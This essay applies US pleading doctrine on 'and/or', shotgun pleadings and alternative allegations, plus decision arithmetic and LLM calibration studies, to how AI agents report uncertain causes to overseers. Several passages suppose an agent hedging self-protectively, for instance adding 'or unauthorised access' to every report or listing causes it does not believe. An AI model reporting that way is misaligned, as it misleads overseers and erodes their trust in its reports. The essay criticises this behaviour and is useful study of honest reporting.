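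Bexis hoped that "and/or" was falling out of use. A search had found 168 cases in which the phrase appeared in the same paragraph as *Twombly* or *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, the 2009 Supreme Court decision that applied *Twombly*'s plausibility standard again. But the number mainly reflects how common the phrase is, since both Supreme Court opinions contain it. Bexis admitted that in some of the cases it was unclear whether the claim had failed because of "and/or" or something else.

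Bexis recommended quoting *Gregory v. Dillard's, Inc.* against "and/or" pleadings, but the case is weaker support than it looks. A group of Black shoppers sued a Missouri department store under a federal law that guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts. Nine of them alleged only that they were "followed and/or otherwise subjected to surveillance based upon their race". Writing for a divided court, Colloton (2009) upheld the dismissal of their claims because the law does not cover surveillance alone and the nine had not alleged any attempt to buy something. Their claims would have failed whichever half of the "and/or" was true, however well their lawyers had worded them.

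Colloton criticized "and/or" in a footnote about a different passage, where the plaintiffs as a group alleged that the store had deterred them from buying, impaired their ability to buy, "and/or" deprived them of services. He objected that this "does not connect any particular plaintiff to any particular allegation". The objection mattered because the plaintiffs' lawyer had asked the court to "lump them together". If one shopper tried to buy a coat and had no trouble, and guards followed another who was only looking, neither would have a claim. Lumped together, they would resemble a shopper whom the guards prevented from buying a coat. The court refused to judge the store by a "hypothetical composite plaintiff".

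An agent can create a composite like this when it reports on many things at once. Suppose it examines twenty customer accounts and writes that an intruder "viewed, altered and/or deleted" them. Perhaps the intruder only viewed nineteen and altered one. The overseer might warn all twenty customers that their data was deleted, or spend a day looking for the one account that needs repair.

"And/or" is worse still after a "not". Bexis quotes a complaint alleging that certain drugs were "not FDA-approved and/or effective". This could mean that the drugs didn't work, or only that the US regulator had not approved them for a particular use. The court read it the second way and held that the plaintiffs had not shown they received less than they paid for. Similarly, if an agent writes "no evidence of data loss and/or intrusion", the reader can't tell whether it looked for both and found neither, or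 ruled out only one.

### Facts that belong to no claim

In *Blow v. Carnival Corporation* (2023), Judge Scola of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed cruise passengers' negligence complaint because of its repeated use of "and/or". One paragraph contained the term sixteen times, and another used it to join ten ways in which Carnival might have breached its duty. Carnival had asked the judge to dismiss the complaint for having too few facts, but the passengers had supplied plenty.

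Scola took "and/or" to mean "both or either". On that reading, any one or more of the ten breaches could be true, which gives 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) combinations. Not every combination matters, since a plaintiff may need only one breach to win. But a plaintiff must often prove several facts together to support one claim, and may offer other facts only as alternatives. Scola could not tell which facts belonged together and which were alternatives, so he could not assess Carnival's arguments or the passengers' replies. He let the passengers try again and advised them to write "either ... or ..." for true alternatives, because it makes the options exclusive.

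Even "either ... or" does not always exclude both. An employer who asks for either a degree or five years' experience is not turning away applicants who have both. A writer who means that only one option can be true should say so.

Lawyers call a complaint like the one against Carnival a shotgun pleading. In a lawsuit against a Florida sheriff's office, Carnes (2015), in *Weiland v. Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office*, reviewed more than sixty decisions on such complaints and sorted them into four rough types:

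- Each count repeats all the counts before it, so that the last one contains the entire complaint.
- The complaint is full of vague or irrelevant facts with no obvious connection to any claim.
- Several claims share a single count.
- The plaintiff makes several claims against several defendants without saying who did what.

All four types fail to give the defendant adequate notice of the claims and the grounds for them. The Eleventh Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, restated the same list in May 2026. It objects partly because of cost. In *Cornelia Spence v. Georgia Diagnostic and Classification Prison* (2025), the court repeated an earlier warning that shotgun pleadings "inexorably" widen discovery. If nobody knows which facts matter, both sides have to investigate all of them.

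Yet Christopher Weiland's own complaint survived in part, although it looked like the first type. He alleged that two deputies had shot him, tasered him and beaten him in his bedroom, then invented a story to cover it up. He set out the facts in 49 paragraphs and began each of his seven counts by repeating all 49. The trial judge dismissed his federal claims, partly for this reason. The appeals court revived the two counts against the deputies. Carnes pointed out that Weiland had grouped his paragraphs under headings, and that thirteen of the paragraphs described the shooting clearly. The deputies had not asked for a more definite statement, and even the trial judge had understood the claims well enough to see that they might succeed.

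Carnes also thought it would not have helped to plead a separate count for each part of the Constitution the shooting might have violated. "Multiplicity does not always equate with clarity," he wrote. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) also reminded judges to make an honest effort to understand a complaint, without demanding "technical exactness".

An agent's closest equivalent of a shotgun pleading is a report that names three possible causes and then attaches forty log extracts. Every extract may be accurate and relevant to something, but the overseer still has to work out which extracts support which cause, something the agent presumably did when it chose them. Meta's Diviner avoids this problem by linking each hypothesis to particular observations. Adding a heading for each cause would not be enough, because an agent could put the same forty extracts under all three.

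### Charging with "and", proving with "or"

American prosecutors write "and" in an indictment where the statute has "or". If a statute makes it a crime to take, carry away or conceal something, the indictment should charge that the defendant took, carried away and concealed it, according to *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Elements*, an archived page of U.S. Department of Justice guidance for prosecutors. The judge then tells the jury that any one of the three is enough. The official reason is that "or" makes the charge uncertain, so the defendant supposedly cannot know which accusation to answer.

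The usual practice does not apply when the statute covers two conceptually different and mutually exclusive kinds of conduct. Half the jurors might then convict the defendant of one and half of the other, without agreeing on what happened.

*The Strange Practice of Indicting in the Conjunctive* calls the rule foolish because changing "or" to "and" gives the defendant no extra information. It quotes Lord Mansfield, who said of an English case in 1757 that he could see no reason to prefer "forged and caused to be forged" to "forged or caused to be forged", since "the defendant must come prepared against both". A Pennsylvania court made the same complaint in 1945 and compared the two wordings to Tweedledum and Tweedledee.

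Nobody seems to know for certain where the rule came from. The article suggests that it began when an indictment could charge only one crime and it was unclear whether, for example, stabbing, punching and kicking someone counted as one crime or three. When a defendant had done all three, prosecutors joined them with "and". If the evidence proved only two, courts sensibly convicted anyway, and "charge with 'and', prove with 'or'" became a habit.

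An agent should not imitate this use of "and". Lawyers know it is a convention in indictments, but an overseer would read the agent's report literally. If the agent reported that the script and a thief deleted the payment records, it would be asserting something the deletion log rules out.

Mansfield's objection also counts against *Macurda*. The newspaper company presumably knew whether it had printed the article, and it could have prepared for both accusations, so the "or" deprived it of little information. But an overseer may have only the agent's report to go on, so the demand for notice that was too strict for a newspaper in 1908 may be about right for an AI agent.

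### Four questions for each option

Rule 8(d)(2) allows a party to plead alternatives, even within a single count, as long as it states them plainly. Introductory accounts of the law sometimes describe disjunctive allegations as defective in themselves, which is wrong for modern civil pleading. *Macurda* held roughly that about an "or" central to a claim, and the Justice Department takes a similar view of indictments in its guidance.

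Judges drew this distinction from the start. In *Shell Petroleum Corporation v. Stueve*, when the federal rules were a few months old in December 1938, Sullivan (1938) accepted that a party could plead alternatives "regardless of consistency". But he objected that the inconsistent allegations in Stueve's counterclaim were "not properly separated", and he could not tell from them why Stueve claimed to be entitled to anything. He gave Stueve ten days to rewrite the counterclaim.

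Some judges have accepted even "and/or". In an Alabama contract case, the plaintiff alleged that a company, Air Engineers, "and/or" an individual, Louis Mason, had taken over the obligations of a contract. Air Engineers argued that the phrase meant both together, so the plaintiff would lose for failing to prove joint liability. Bloodworth, in *Air Engineers, Inc. v. Reese*, read the phrase as "or" and found no fault with the complaint. He was writing only for himself, and he listed other courts that had called the phrase "slovenly pleading" and "textually dangerous". The danger was that the result depended on whether a judge read it as "and" or "or". Still, his conclusion seems right, because the plaintiff had named two possible parties to one identified contract, and each could answer the allegation.

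The bad examples all contain an unmoored disjunction, an "or" whose options the writer has not tied to particular facts, people or consequences. A reader could test for one by asking four questions about each option. These questions are a proposal based on the cases, and none of the courts laid down such a test.

Each option should describe a specific event. The libel defendant who accused the plaintiff of defrauding "divers persons" did not describe one.

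A report should say who acted. In the boxing case, Torres's liability depended on who had unscrambled the signal. If the agent doesn't know who acted, it should say so, and not hide the gap behind a list of everyone who might have been involved. If a report covers several victims or machines, it should also make clear which of them each option concerns.

A report that lists several options should show the reader what supports each one in particular. The complaint against Carnival did not do this, despite its many facts. If the same evidence supports all the options equally, the report should say so, so that the reader doesn't treat that evidence as a reason to choose between them.

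The reader should know what would be different if each option were the true one. If nothing would be different, the options don't need separate accounts. In *Barnes*, the offence was the same whether the libel was in a letter or a pamphlet. Similarly, if an agent reports that a server failed at 2:04 or 2:05 and the repair is the same, one account of the failure is enough.

An agent can answer all four questions without knowing which option is true, as long as it knows what each option involves. If it can't explain what an option involves, it has probably not investigated enough to include it, or should say plainly that the option is a guess.

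### What readers hear in "or"

The test requires more than logical truth. In elementary logic, "A or B" is true whenever at least one of them is true. If the agent knew the script had deleted the records, it could add "or a burglar did it" and the sentence would still be true. But in ordinary speech it would be badly misleading, for reasons that also explain what an overseer expects from a list of possibilities.

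If someone tells you that Anna is in the kitchen or the garden, you will assume they don't know which, because they would have told you if they did. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of inference an implicature. The speaker hasn't said "I don't know", and the inference can be wrong. A quiz host who says that the answer is Peru or Chile knows which it is. But an agent's overseer reasonably expects the most informative answer the agent can give. If the agent has good evidence for the script but writes "or" out of caution, the overseer will wrongly conclude that it has no idea which explanation is right.

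You will also assume that, as far as the speaker knows, Anna could be in either place. If the speaker had just come from the garden and found it empty, mentioning the garden would be a kind of deception, even though the whole sentence might be true. An agent that adds "or unauthorised access" to every report to protect itself misleads its overseer in the same way. The overseer either investigates intrusions that were never a real possibility or learns to ignore the phrase, even when the warning is real.

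Finally, "the kitchen or the garden" suggests a next step more clearly than "somewhere at home" does. It names two possibilities, and the natural thing to do is look in one of them. A good "or" in a report likewise shows the overseer what is left to find out, so it is odd for the agent to stop there if it knows how to find out.

The agent wrote of the payment records, "A script error and/or unauthorised access may have occurred." Neither option describes a particular fact. The agent did not identify the script or state that the error deleted anything, and "unauthorised access" could mean that someone looked at the records without changing them. The agent did not even mention that records are missing. It also gave no evidence and did not identify who might have accessed the records. The overseer has to work out the consequences alone.

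Taken literally, the sentence excludes nothing. "And/or" allows for either cause or both, and "may" allows for neither being the cause. Two managers could approve the report even if one believed the cause was a bug and the other believed it was a thief. The exception for indictments is meant to prevent a similar split among jurors.

The agent could have written this instead:

> Either the migration script deleted the missing payment records, or an unknown person did so with a stolen credential. A single command deleted them all, so only one of these explanations can be right. The deletion log fits both equally well. If the script did it, the script needs repair before anyone runs it again. If a thief did it, the credential may still work. Running the script on a copy of the old database would help show which happened.

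This version is about eight times as long, and the agent is no more certain than before. But the agent now makes claims that the overseer can check, some of which could turn out to be wrong.

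## What follows from "A or B"

The overseer now has a useful report that either the migration script deleted the missing payment records or someone did so with a stolen credential. It is still unclear what the overseer may do based on that report. American courts have used two rules for complaints that plead alternatives, each suited to a different kind of decision. Some courts would not hear a claim unless every alternative in it justified a remedy, while the federal courts let a claim go ahead if a single alternative does.

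### The hot water in Maysville

Jesse Hoffman broke through a sidewalk in Maysville, Kentucky, and fell into a pool of hot water. A company had laid a wooden sewer there with the city's permission, and Hoffman sued the city. Hoffman's first petition was sound, according to Tulkoff's *Alternative Pleading in Kentucky* (1951). He alleged that the sewer was defective under the sidewalk, and that the city knew of the danger or would have known with ordinary care. He then amended the petition to say that the water had collected either under the sidewalk or on the company's private land, and that he did not know which.

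Hoffman lost the case because of the amendment. In *Hoffman v. City of Maysville* (1906), Kentucky's highest court held that both alternatives had to give him a claim against the city. He had a claim if the water was under the sidewalk, but not if it was on private land, which the city had no duty to inspect. OpenJurist's *123 Ky* lists the points argued in the appeal, including whether the city would be liable even if Hoffman had fallen through on private property beside the street. He needed the answer to be yes, because then he would have had a claim wherever the pool was.

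Under this principle, which could be called the weakest-alternative rule, a statement in the alternative supports a result only if every alternative does. Alabama's courts also applied it, as in *Shelby Iron Co. v. Bean* (1918), where a worker injured in an explosion at an ironworks alleged that the furnace or its stack was defective. The court treated this as if he had mentioned only the furnace, and found the allegation too vague because a furnace has many parts.

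The rule looks harsh in both cases, but the Alabama Supreme Court's *Pickens County v. National Surety Co* (1934) shows why a court might want it. More than $23,000 was missing from a county treasurer's accounts, and the county sought payment from a company that had guaranteed the treasurer. The guarantee began in January 1932, and the company argued that almost $17,000 had gone missing before then. The county alleged that on 1 January the treasurer received this sum, had it in his hands, or owed the county credit for it. The last alternative could be true even if the money had already gone, in which case the company owed nothing for it. The court found that alternative defective, which seems right, because nobody should have to pay based on an allegation that would be just as true if they owed nothing.

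### Acting without knowing which

The weakest-alternative rule relies on what logicians call proof by cases. If A or B is true, and C follows from each of them, then C is true, and nobody has to find out which of A and B is true. The Oregon Supreme Court (1933) described an earlier case of this kind, in which a plaintiff could not know whether a train crew had thrown a stick of wood from the train or carelessly let it fall. The railway was liable either way. Similarly, Foster (1931), in *Louisville N. R. Co. v. Smith*, allowed a plaintiff to list several careless acts as alternatives, provided that each was enough for a claim and the plaintiff alleged that each had caused the harm.

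An overseer can use proof by cases to act on an unresolved report. Whether the script or a thief deleted the payment records, the company needs Friday's backup to replace them, so the overseer can order everyone to leave the backup alone before anyone knows the cause. The same argument does not justify locking staff out of their accounts, because that achieves nothing if the script deleted the records.

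Proof by cases works only if the list of cases is complete. Kentucky's code of practice, which the state's Court of Appeals quoted in 1897, addressed this by letting a party plead alternative facts only if the party stated that one of them was true and admitted not knowing which. The court did not always believe that admission. Tulkoff describes a seller of logs who pleaded that a lumber company either owed him money under a contract or had wrongfully taken the logs. The court replied that a party must be presumed to know which was true.

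The first half of the formula matters just as much. Without it, "A or B" could be two suggestions from a longer list, and a conclusion wouldn't follow just because both supported it. An agent often can't honestly promise that one of its alternatives is true, but it can say how sure it is. If it is 95% sure that the cause is on its list, and every cause on the list calls for keeping the backup, then there is at least a 95% chance that keeping the backup is right.

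Kentucky let parties use the formula for facts but not for defendants. In the 1897 case, a man who had shipped three carloads of hogs to Cincinnati alleged that one carload had been swapped for inferior animals. He sued two railway companies without saying which was at fault, and lost against both. Tulkoff thought the distinction was purely historical and wanted Kentucky to abolish it. But the distinction makes some sense if a court applies the weakest-alternative rule to each defendant in turn. "One railway or the other swapped the hogs" is no basis for making either railway pay, because each did nothing wrong under one of the alternatives.

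But the owner of the hogs had only filed a complaint. He was not yet asking the court to make anyone pay, and the railways were better placed than he was to know what had happened to his animals.

### Starting an inquiry

Hoffman's case has the same problem. His first petition could have gone forward if he had left it alone, and so claimed to know more than he did. He lost because he admitted he was unsure where the water had been. An overseer who rejected every report containing one harmless explanation would teach agents to leave such explanations out.

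Under the federal any-one-suffices rule, Hoffman could have continued on the sidewalk alternative and tried to find out where the pool was. Tulkoff recommended this rule for Kentucky, pointing out that a court could strike out the bad alternative and keep the good one. But he thought the federal rules were too lax in not requiring a party to declare that it did not know which alternative was true, and he wanted Kentucky to keep that requirement. Combining the federal rule with this declaration would suit AI reports well. In 1973 Alabama adopted the rule that is now *Ala. R. Civ. P. 8*, under which a bad alternative no longer invalidates a good one.

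Gregory Hankin had defended alternative pleading in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1924. In a passage Tulkoff quotes, he wrote that relaxing the old ban had spared the courts "many useless battles", and that "a disjunction does not necessarily imply uncertainty". People mostly write "or" because they are uncertain, but lawyers also used "uncertainty" for a fault in a pleading, when the other side could not tell what it had to answer. Hoffman was uncertain about the pool, but his petition made clear to the city what he was alleging.

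A cautious writer leaves some alternatives out under the weakest-alternative rule, because each one added is another way to lose. Adding one can do no harm under the any-one-suffices rule, so a careless writer includes everything. Kentucky's courts set no limit on the number of alternatives. In one case about a man's death, they accepted three possible acts of negligence and saw no reason why the code should allow only two. Under the federal rule, the separate duty of inquiry in Rule 11 keeps writers honest about what they list.

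The any-one-suffices rule also applies only to the start of a case. The stricter test applies again when somebody asks the court to act. McConnell, writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, describes a 2019 Arizona appeal, *Cook v. Hawkins*. A patient sued both the surgeon and the manufacturer after a knee replacement failed. The doctor who later treated the patient swore that either the surgeon had failed to size or lock one of the parts correctly, or the part's locking mechanism was defective. The court dismissed the claims against both before trial because this evidence did not show that either particular defendant was probably to blame.

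McConnell draws a lesson from a student competition at Harvard, where Justice Thurgood Marshall interrupted a contestant's alternative theories by growling "Choose one!" This is good advice for someone who knows the answer, but the doctor in *Cook* may not have known it, and choosing would then have meant swearing to a guess. The patient lacked evidence that would distinguish a surgeon's mistake from a manufacturer's.

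Courts sometimes act against both defendants. Porat and Posner (2012), in *Aggregation and Law*, discuss *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit by one of them but could not prove which. The court held both hunters liable, and under the rule that grew out of the case, each defendant escapes liability only by proving that he did not cause the harm. The justification is that the careless people, rather than the victim, should bear the risk of a mistake. This rule would not have helped the patient in *Cook*, who had not shown that both defendants did something wrong. Similarly, a company could fairly suspend two contractors who had both broken the rules by sharing their passwords, while it worked out which password a thief had used, but it could not fairly suspend two employees merely because one of them must have been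 careless.

Computer scientists who study formal argumentation have names for the two standards. They draw arguments as a network showing which ones attack which, then look for the largest groups in which no argument attacks another and some member counters each attack from outside. "The script did it" and "a thief did it" attack each other, so they belong to separate groups. A conclusion is sceptically acceptable if it holds in every group, and credulously acceptable if it holds in at least one. "Keep the backup" is sceptically acceptable. "The stolen credential may still work" is only credulously acceptable, but that is the right standard for deciding whether something is worth looking into.

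### Restore, lock or look first

Neither rule covers decisions where the overseer can't wait for certainty and no response is right in every case. As an example with invented figures, suppose the overseer of the payment records measures each response by the hours of work it takes.

Restoring the records from the backup takes up 2 hours if the script was to blame. If there is a thief, it takes up 100 hours, because the thief can still get in and do the same damage again. Locking the staff's accounts takes up 10 hours if there is a thief and 20 if there isn't, because staff then sit idle while the security team searches for an intruder who isn't there. The overseer could also ask the security team for the access log, which the agent has no permission to open. Reading the log takes 3 hours, and we assume for now that it always reveals the cause. The overseer would then restore the records if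 the script did it, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5 hours, or lock the accounts if a thief did, for a total of 3 + 10 = 13 hours.

Let p be the probability that there is a thief, so the probability that the script was to blame is 1 − p. The expected cost of a response is the average of its two costs, weighted by these probabilities. For restoring, this is 2(1 − p) + 100p = 2 + 98p.

| Response | Hours lost if the script did it | Hours lost if a thief did it | Expected hours lost |
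|---|---|---|---|
| Restore from backup | 2 | 100 | 2 + 98p |
| Lock the accounts | 20 | 10 | 20 − 10p |
| Read the log, then choose | 5 | 13 | 5 + 8p |

If there were no log, the overseer would have to choose between restoring and locking. Both lose the same number of hours on average when 2 + 98p = 20 − 10p, where p is the chance of a thief. This gives p = 1/6, or about 17%. Restoring is better below that chance, and locking is better above it. At 10%, restoring loses 11.8 hours on average and locking loses 19. At 25%, restoring loses 26.5 and locking loses 17.5. The overseer would therefore need to know whether the chance of a thief is nearer 10% or 25%, and a language model may not be able to estimate it that precisely.

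The best choice depends much less on p when reading the log is an option. Reading it first is better than restoring straight away if 5 + 8p is less than 2 + 98p, which is true when p is above 1/30, or about 3%. It is better than locking straight away if 5 + 8p is less than 20 − 10p, which is true when p is below 5/6, or about 83%. Two experts could therefore put the chance of a thief at 10% and 60% and still agree to read the log first.

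So an agent that can't give a precise probability can still guide its overseer by reporting "the script or a thief, and the access log will show which". If the agent leaves out the log, the overseer must again guess whether the probability is above or below 17%. This is the best practical argument for attaching a test to every "or".

A test is worth running only if it doesn't take too long. If reading the log took c hours instead of 3, it would be the best response for any p between c/90 and 1 − c/18. This range narrows as c grows and disappears at 15 hours. The Supreme Court had the cost of discovery in mind when it required more of complaints in *Twombly*. An agent that names a test should therefore also roughly estimate the time and effort it would take.

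The test also has to be reliable, and logs often aren't. Suppose this log misses one thief in ten, and an overseer who sees a clean log restores the records. When the log misses a thief, the total is 3 + 100 = 103 hours. The average time if there is a thief rises from 13 hours to 22, and the expected time becomes 5 + 17p. Reading the log first is now best for p between 1/27 and 5/9, or about 4% to 56%. The lower limit has hardly moved, but the upper one has fallen from 83%. When a thief is likely, the overseer should lock the accounts without waiting for the log, because it might miss the thief.

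### Planning for the worst

An overseer who distrusts all these probabilities could instead choose the response whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule often called minimax. At worst, restoring loses 100 hours and locking loses 20. With a perfect log, reading it first loses at most 13 hours, so an overseer using minimax would read the log first. That response also has the lowest expected loss for most values of p.

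The agreement no longer holds if the log is even slightly unreliable. If the log can miss a thief at all, even one in a million, the worst outcome of relying on it is a loss of 103 hours, and the rule switches to locking the accounts. Under this rule, the overseer would also lock the accounts when the chance of a thief is 1%, although locking then loses 19.9 hours on average and restoring loses about 3.

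Minimax has a particular weakness when an agent writes the list of alternatives. Because the rule ignores probability, one frightening but far-fetched alternative can decide the outcome. If an agent added "or unauthorised access" to every report, its overseer would be locking accounts every week. The rule is more reasonable when nobody has any basis for a probability and the worst outcome would destroy the company, which losing 103 hours would not.

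### Two accounts at 40%

In most civil cases, courts ask only whether the plaintiff's claim has a probability above 50%, without weighing the harm from each possible mistake as the overseer did. The overseer's threshold for locking the accounts was only 1/6 because the two possible mistakes were so unequal. Restoring when there is a thief loses 90 more hours than locking would have, while locking when there is no thief loses 18 more hours than restoring would have. The threshold is therefore 18 ÷ (18 + 90), or 1/6. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the formula would give 1/2. Porat and Posner suggest that the law probably rests on a similar assumption about civil claims, that the harm from too much liability balances the harm from too little at 50%.

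Under the 50% threshold, a plaintiff can lose even when at least one of their claims is probably valid. In one of Porat and Posner's examples, a driver hits someone, who sues on the grounds that the driver was careless and that the vehicle was inherently dangerous, which would make the driver liable however carefully they drove. The evidence gives each claim a 40% chance of being valid, so a court rejects both. But if the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the other, the chance that both are false is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. There is therefore a 64% chance that at least one is valid and the driver owes the victim money.

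The chance that at least one account is valid depends on how the two are related. Porat and Posner also consider claims that partly depend on each other, where B's chance drops to 20% if A is false. The chance that both are false is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the chance that at least one is valid is 52%. If the accounts exclude each other, as the script and the thief do, that chance is 80%.

| Relation between two accounts at 40% each | Chance that both are true | Chance that at least one is true |
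|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 0% | 80% |
| They are independent | 16% | 64% |
| B falls to 20% if A is false | 28% | 52% |
| They stand or fall together | 40% | 40% |

In each row, the last figure is 80% minus the chance that both accounts are true, because adding 40% and 40% counts that chance twice. For any two given probabilities, it is more likely that one of the accounts is right if they contradict each other, although readers tend to trust a report less when its accounts do so.

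Courts already add probabilities sometimes. Porat and Posner explain that if a parked car rolls down a hill into somebody, a jury can find the driver careless without deciding whether they forgot the brake, left the car out of parking gear or failed to turn the wheels towards the kerb. Courts will not add probabilities across separate claims. Porat and Posner think this is inconsistent and often unjust, though they accept that dividing the law into separate claims makes it cheaper to apply and easier to obey.

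Combining the probabilities of separate claims does not always help the plaintiff. Suppose two doctors at one hospital may each have negligently caused a different injury to the same patient. If each allegation has a 60% chance of being true, a court today would make the hospital pay for both injuries. But if the allegations are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36%, while the chance that at least one is true is 84%. Porat and Posner would have the hospital pay for one injury, but if the injuries differ in severity, it isn't obvious which one. Cohen (2013) proposes a "median outcome rule" for setting damages in such cases, without taking a side on whether courts should aggregate claims.

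According to Porat and Posner, Clermont (2013) opposes this kind of aggregation altogether and denies that the puzzles behind their article exist. He presents his own theory of proof as a solution to the best known of these puzzles, the conjunction paradox. In that paradox, a plaintiff who proves carelessness and causation with 60% probability each can win, although multiplying the two gives only a 36% chance that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. If courts should not multiply the parts of a claim, it is less clear that they should combine separate claims by the same arithmetic.

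There is also a practical objection that an agent could combine many weak guesses into a high probability. In Porat and Posner's opening example, you decline a dinner invitation for next week because you might be tired, your children might need help with their homework, or you might have to prepare for work. Each is unlikely, but it is quite probable that at least one will happen. Your friend would still not be impressed. Similarly, an agent could list ten unrelated ways in which an intruder might have got in, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them happened. But the ten figures may all be guesses, and if each should have been 2%, the combined chance falls to 18%.

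Where the individual probabilities have some basis, it makes sense to add them when the accounts call for the same response and keep them separate when they don't. The driver of the runaway car owes the same money for the same injury whatever they forgot, so the probabilities should be added. In *Cook*, the surgeon would have had to pay for one mistake and the manufacturer for the other, so the sum would not have helped the court decide what either one owed.

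Suppose the agent assigns 40% to the script, 40% to a thief, and 20% to causes it has not thought of. Neither explanation is more likely than not, but there is an 80% chance that one of them is right. That total resembles the guarantee attached to a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. The 80% is a good reason to keep Friday's backup, which is needed under either explanation. Only the 40% for a thief supports locking the accounts, and an overseer who saw just the 80% would not know how much of it was for the thief.

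## Whether a model's listed possibilities match what it knows

The overseer's calculations used one probability for the script and another for the thief, and the agent may have had no basis for either. It might write "the script or a thief" because its evidence supports both explanations, or because it has settled on the script and added the thief to protect itself in case it is wrong. The wording would be the same in both cases, although the agent is in doubt only in the first.

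A court can do little more than ask litigants about their doubts, but researchers can ask a language model the same question fifty times, compare its confidence with its accuracy on thousands of questions, and raise the penalty for mistakes to see whether it becomes more careful. Most of this work uses short factual questions because researchers need to know the right answers. An investigation that takes an agent hours is harder to repeat and grade, so the results are only a rough guide to how agents report on real incidents.

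### Confidence and accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose an agent reports 100 findings at 70% confidence, of which 50 are right, and another 100 at 90%, of which 80 are right. The gaps are 20 and 10 points. Their average, 15 points, is the expected calibration error.

If an agent expresses doubt in words, someone first has to convert the words into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) paid people to rate hedged sentences from 0 to 100 and trained a small model to predict the ratings. They then had larger models answer short factual questions, with and without an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

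| Model | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge | Right answers sound surer than wrong ones, no instruction | Right answers sound surer than wrong ones, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 48 points | 34 points | 76% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 points | 47 points | 50% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 points | 20 points | 62% | 82% |

The last two columns give the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. They matter because calibration alone isn't enough. A model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer can't tell which answers to trust.

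Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly when told to hedge, which suggests that it had useful information about its own reliability and was leaving it out. GPT-5 hardly changed, although it did better when the researchers let it reason for longer. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may hedge better without being told. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for percentages worked far less well than telling it to hedge, with an error of 49 points. But readers disagree less about a number than about a phrase like "I believe the answer is apple", which Tao and colleagues point out someone could reasonably take to mean 30% or 70%.

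All these figures concern one answer at a time, so they leave out the alternatives.

### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers can therefore check a list of alternatives by asking the question many times and comparing the answers with the list. If an agent blames the script in 30 of 50 runs and a thief in the other 20, a report that mentions only the script is incomplete, and one that adds a failing disk includes a possibility that came up in none of the runs.

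In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) devised a score for how well a summary matches the spread of a model's own answers. They take a new answer from the model, hide one word, and have a second model guess the word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading fifty sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the fifty answers, the two guesses should agree.

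Researchers looked closely at one large model, Qwen2.5 72B, and found mistakes in both directions. When they told it to reason about the possible answers and summarise them, it listed several options on 36% of the questions even though its sampled answers all agreed. When it gave only its single most likely answer, it left out real alternatives on 46% of the questions. Models trained specifically to reason did no better at describing their own uncertainty.

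The researchers got better results with a simpler method, in which they drew 10 or 20 separate answers from the model and then had it summarise them. On one set of questions, these summaries contained the true answer 76% of the time, compared with 71% for single answers, so some of the extra possibilities were correct. Sampling 20 answers took about three times as long as producing one, which is acceptable for a trivia question but may not be for an investigation.

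Padding can also raise this score. Kirchhof and colleagues admit that a "summary" made by pasting all fifty answers together would probably score very well, and they recommend always reporting the summary's length alongside the score.

Repeated sampling also measures only what the model tends to answer, which may be wrong every time. Mehta and Datta's older model often gave the same wrong answer in most of its ten runs, and would have looked certain on this test. Sampling can't show whether the agent has checked the available evidence, either. A 30–20 split between the script and a thief may describe the agent's uncertainty accurately, but the doubt is not yet genuine if the agent never opened the sign-in records.

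### Acting on stated confidence

If someone says they are only half sure that a mushroom is safe and then eats it, we have some reason to doubt that they were so unsure. Researchers test models in a similar way by heavily penalizing mistakes.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions worth one point each. Declining to answer scored nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the round. If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51% when wrong answers lost 10 points or more, but like the other models, it still answered nearly everything. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

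The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the rule themselves, counting an answer only if the stated confidence was high enough. Average scores, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero for GPT-5 nano and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. The stated confidence was therefore somewhat useful, but a model that declined every question would have scored zero, which is better than either result.

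*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers first measured each model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. Lower confidence was a much better predictor of declining than the other explanations they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern of internal activity typical of confident answers made it decline less often, and adding the reverse pattern made it decline more often. The researchers also told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and found that the models used their confidence to do so.

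The two results may be compatible. Kumaran and colleagues told their models the threshold, whereas the models in the other experiment had to work it out from the penalty. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that models are bad at this kind of calculation. Given the relevant probabilities and score losses, seven models chose the action with the higher expected score only 59% to 69% of the time. When the researchers supplied both expected scores, so that the models only had to pick the larger, they chose correctly between 83% and nearly 100% of the time.

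In that study's main experiment, each model could answer a question itself or consult an expert at a penalty to its score. With the largest penalty, even a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model, so asking was always a mistake. The seven models still asked in 21% to 94% of trials. They asked more often when they were less confident, so their requests gave some information about their confidence. But an overseer who reads "script or thief, please advise" can't assume that the agent has considered whether the question is worth the overseer's time.

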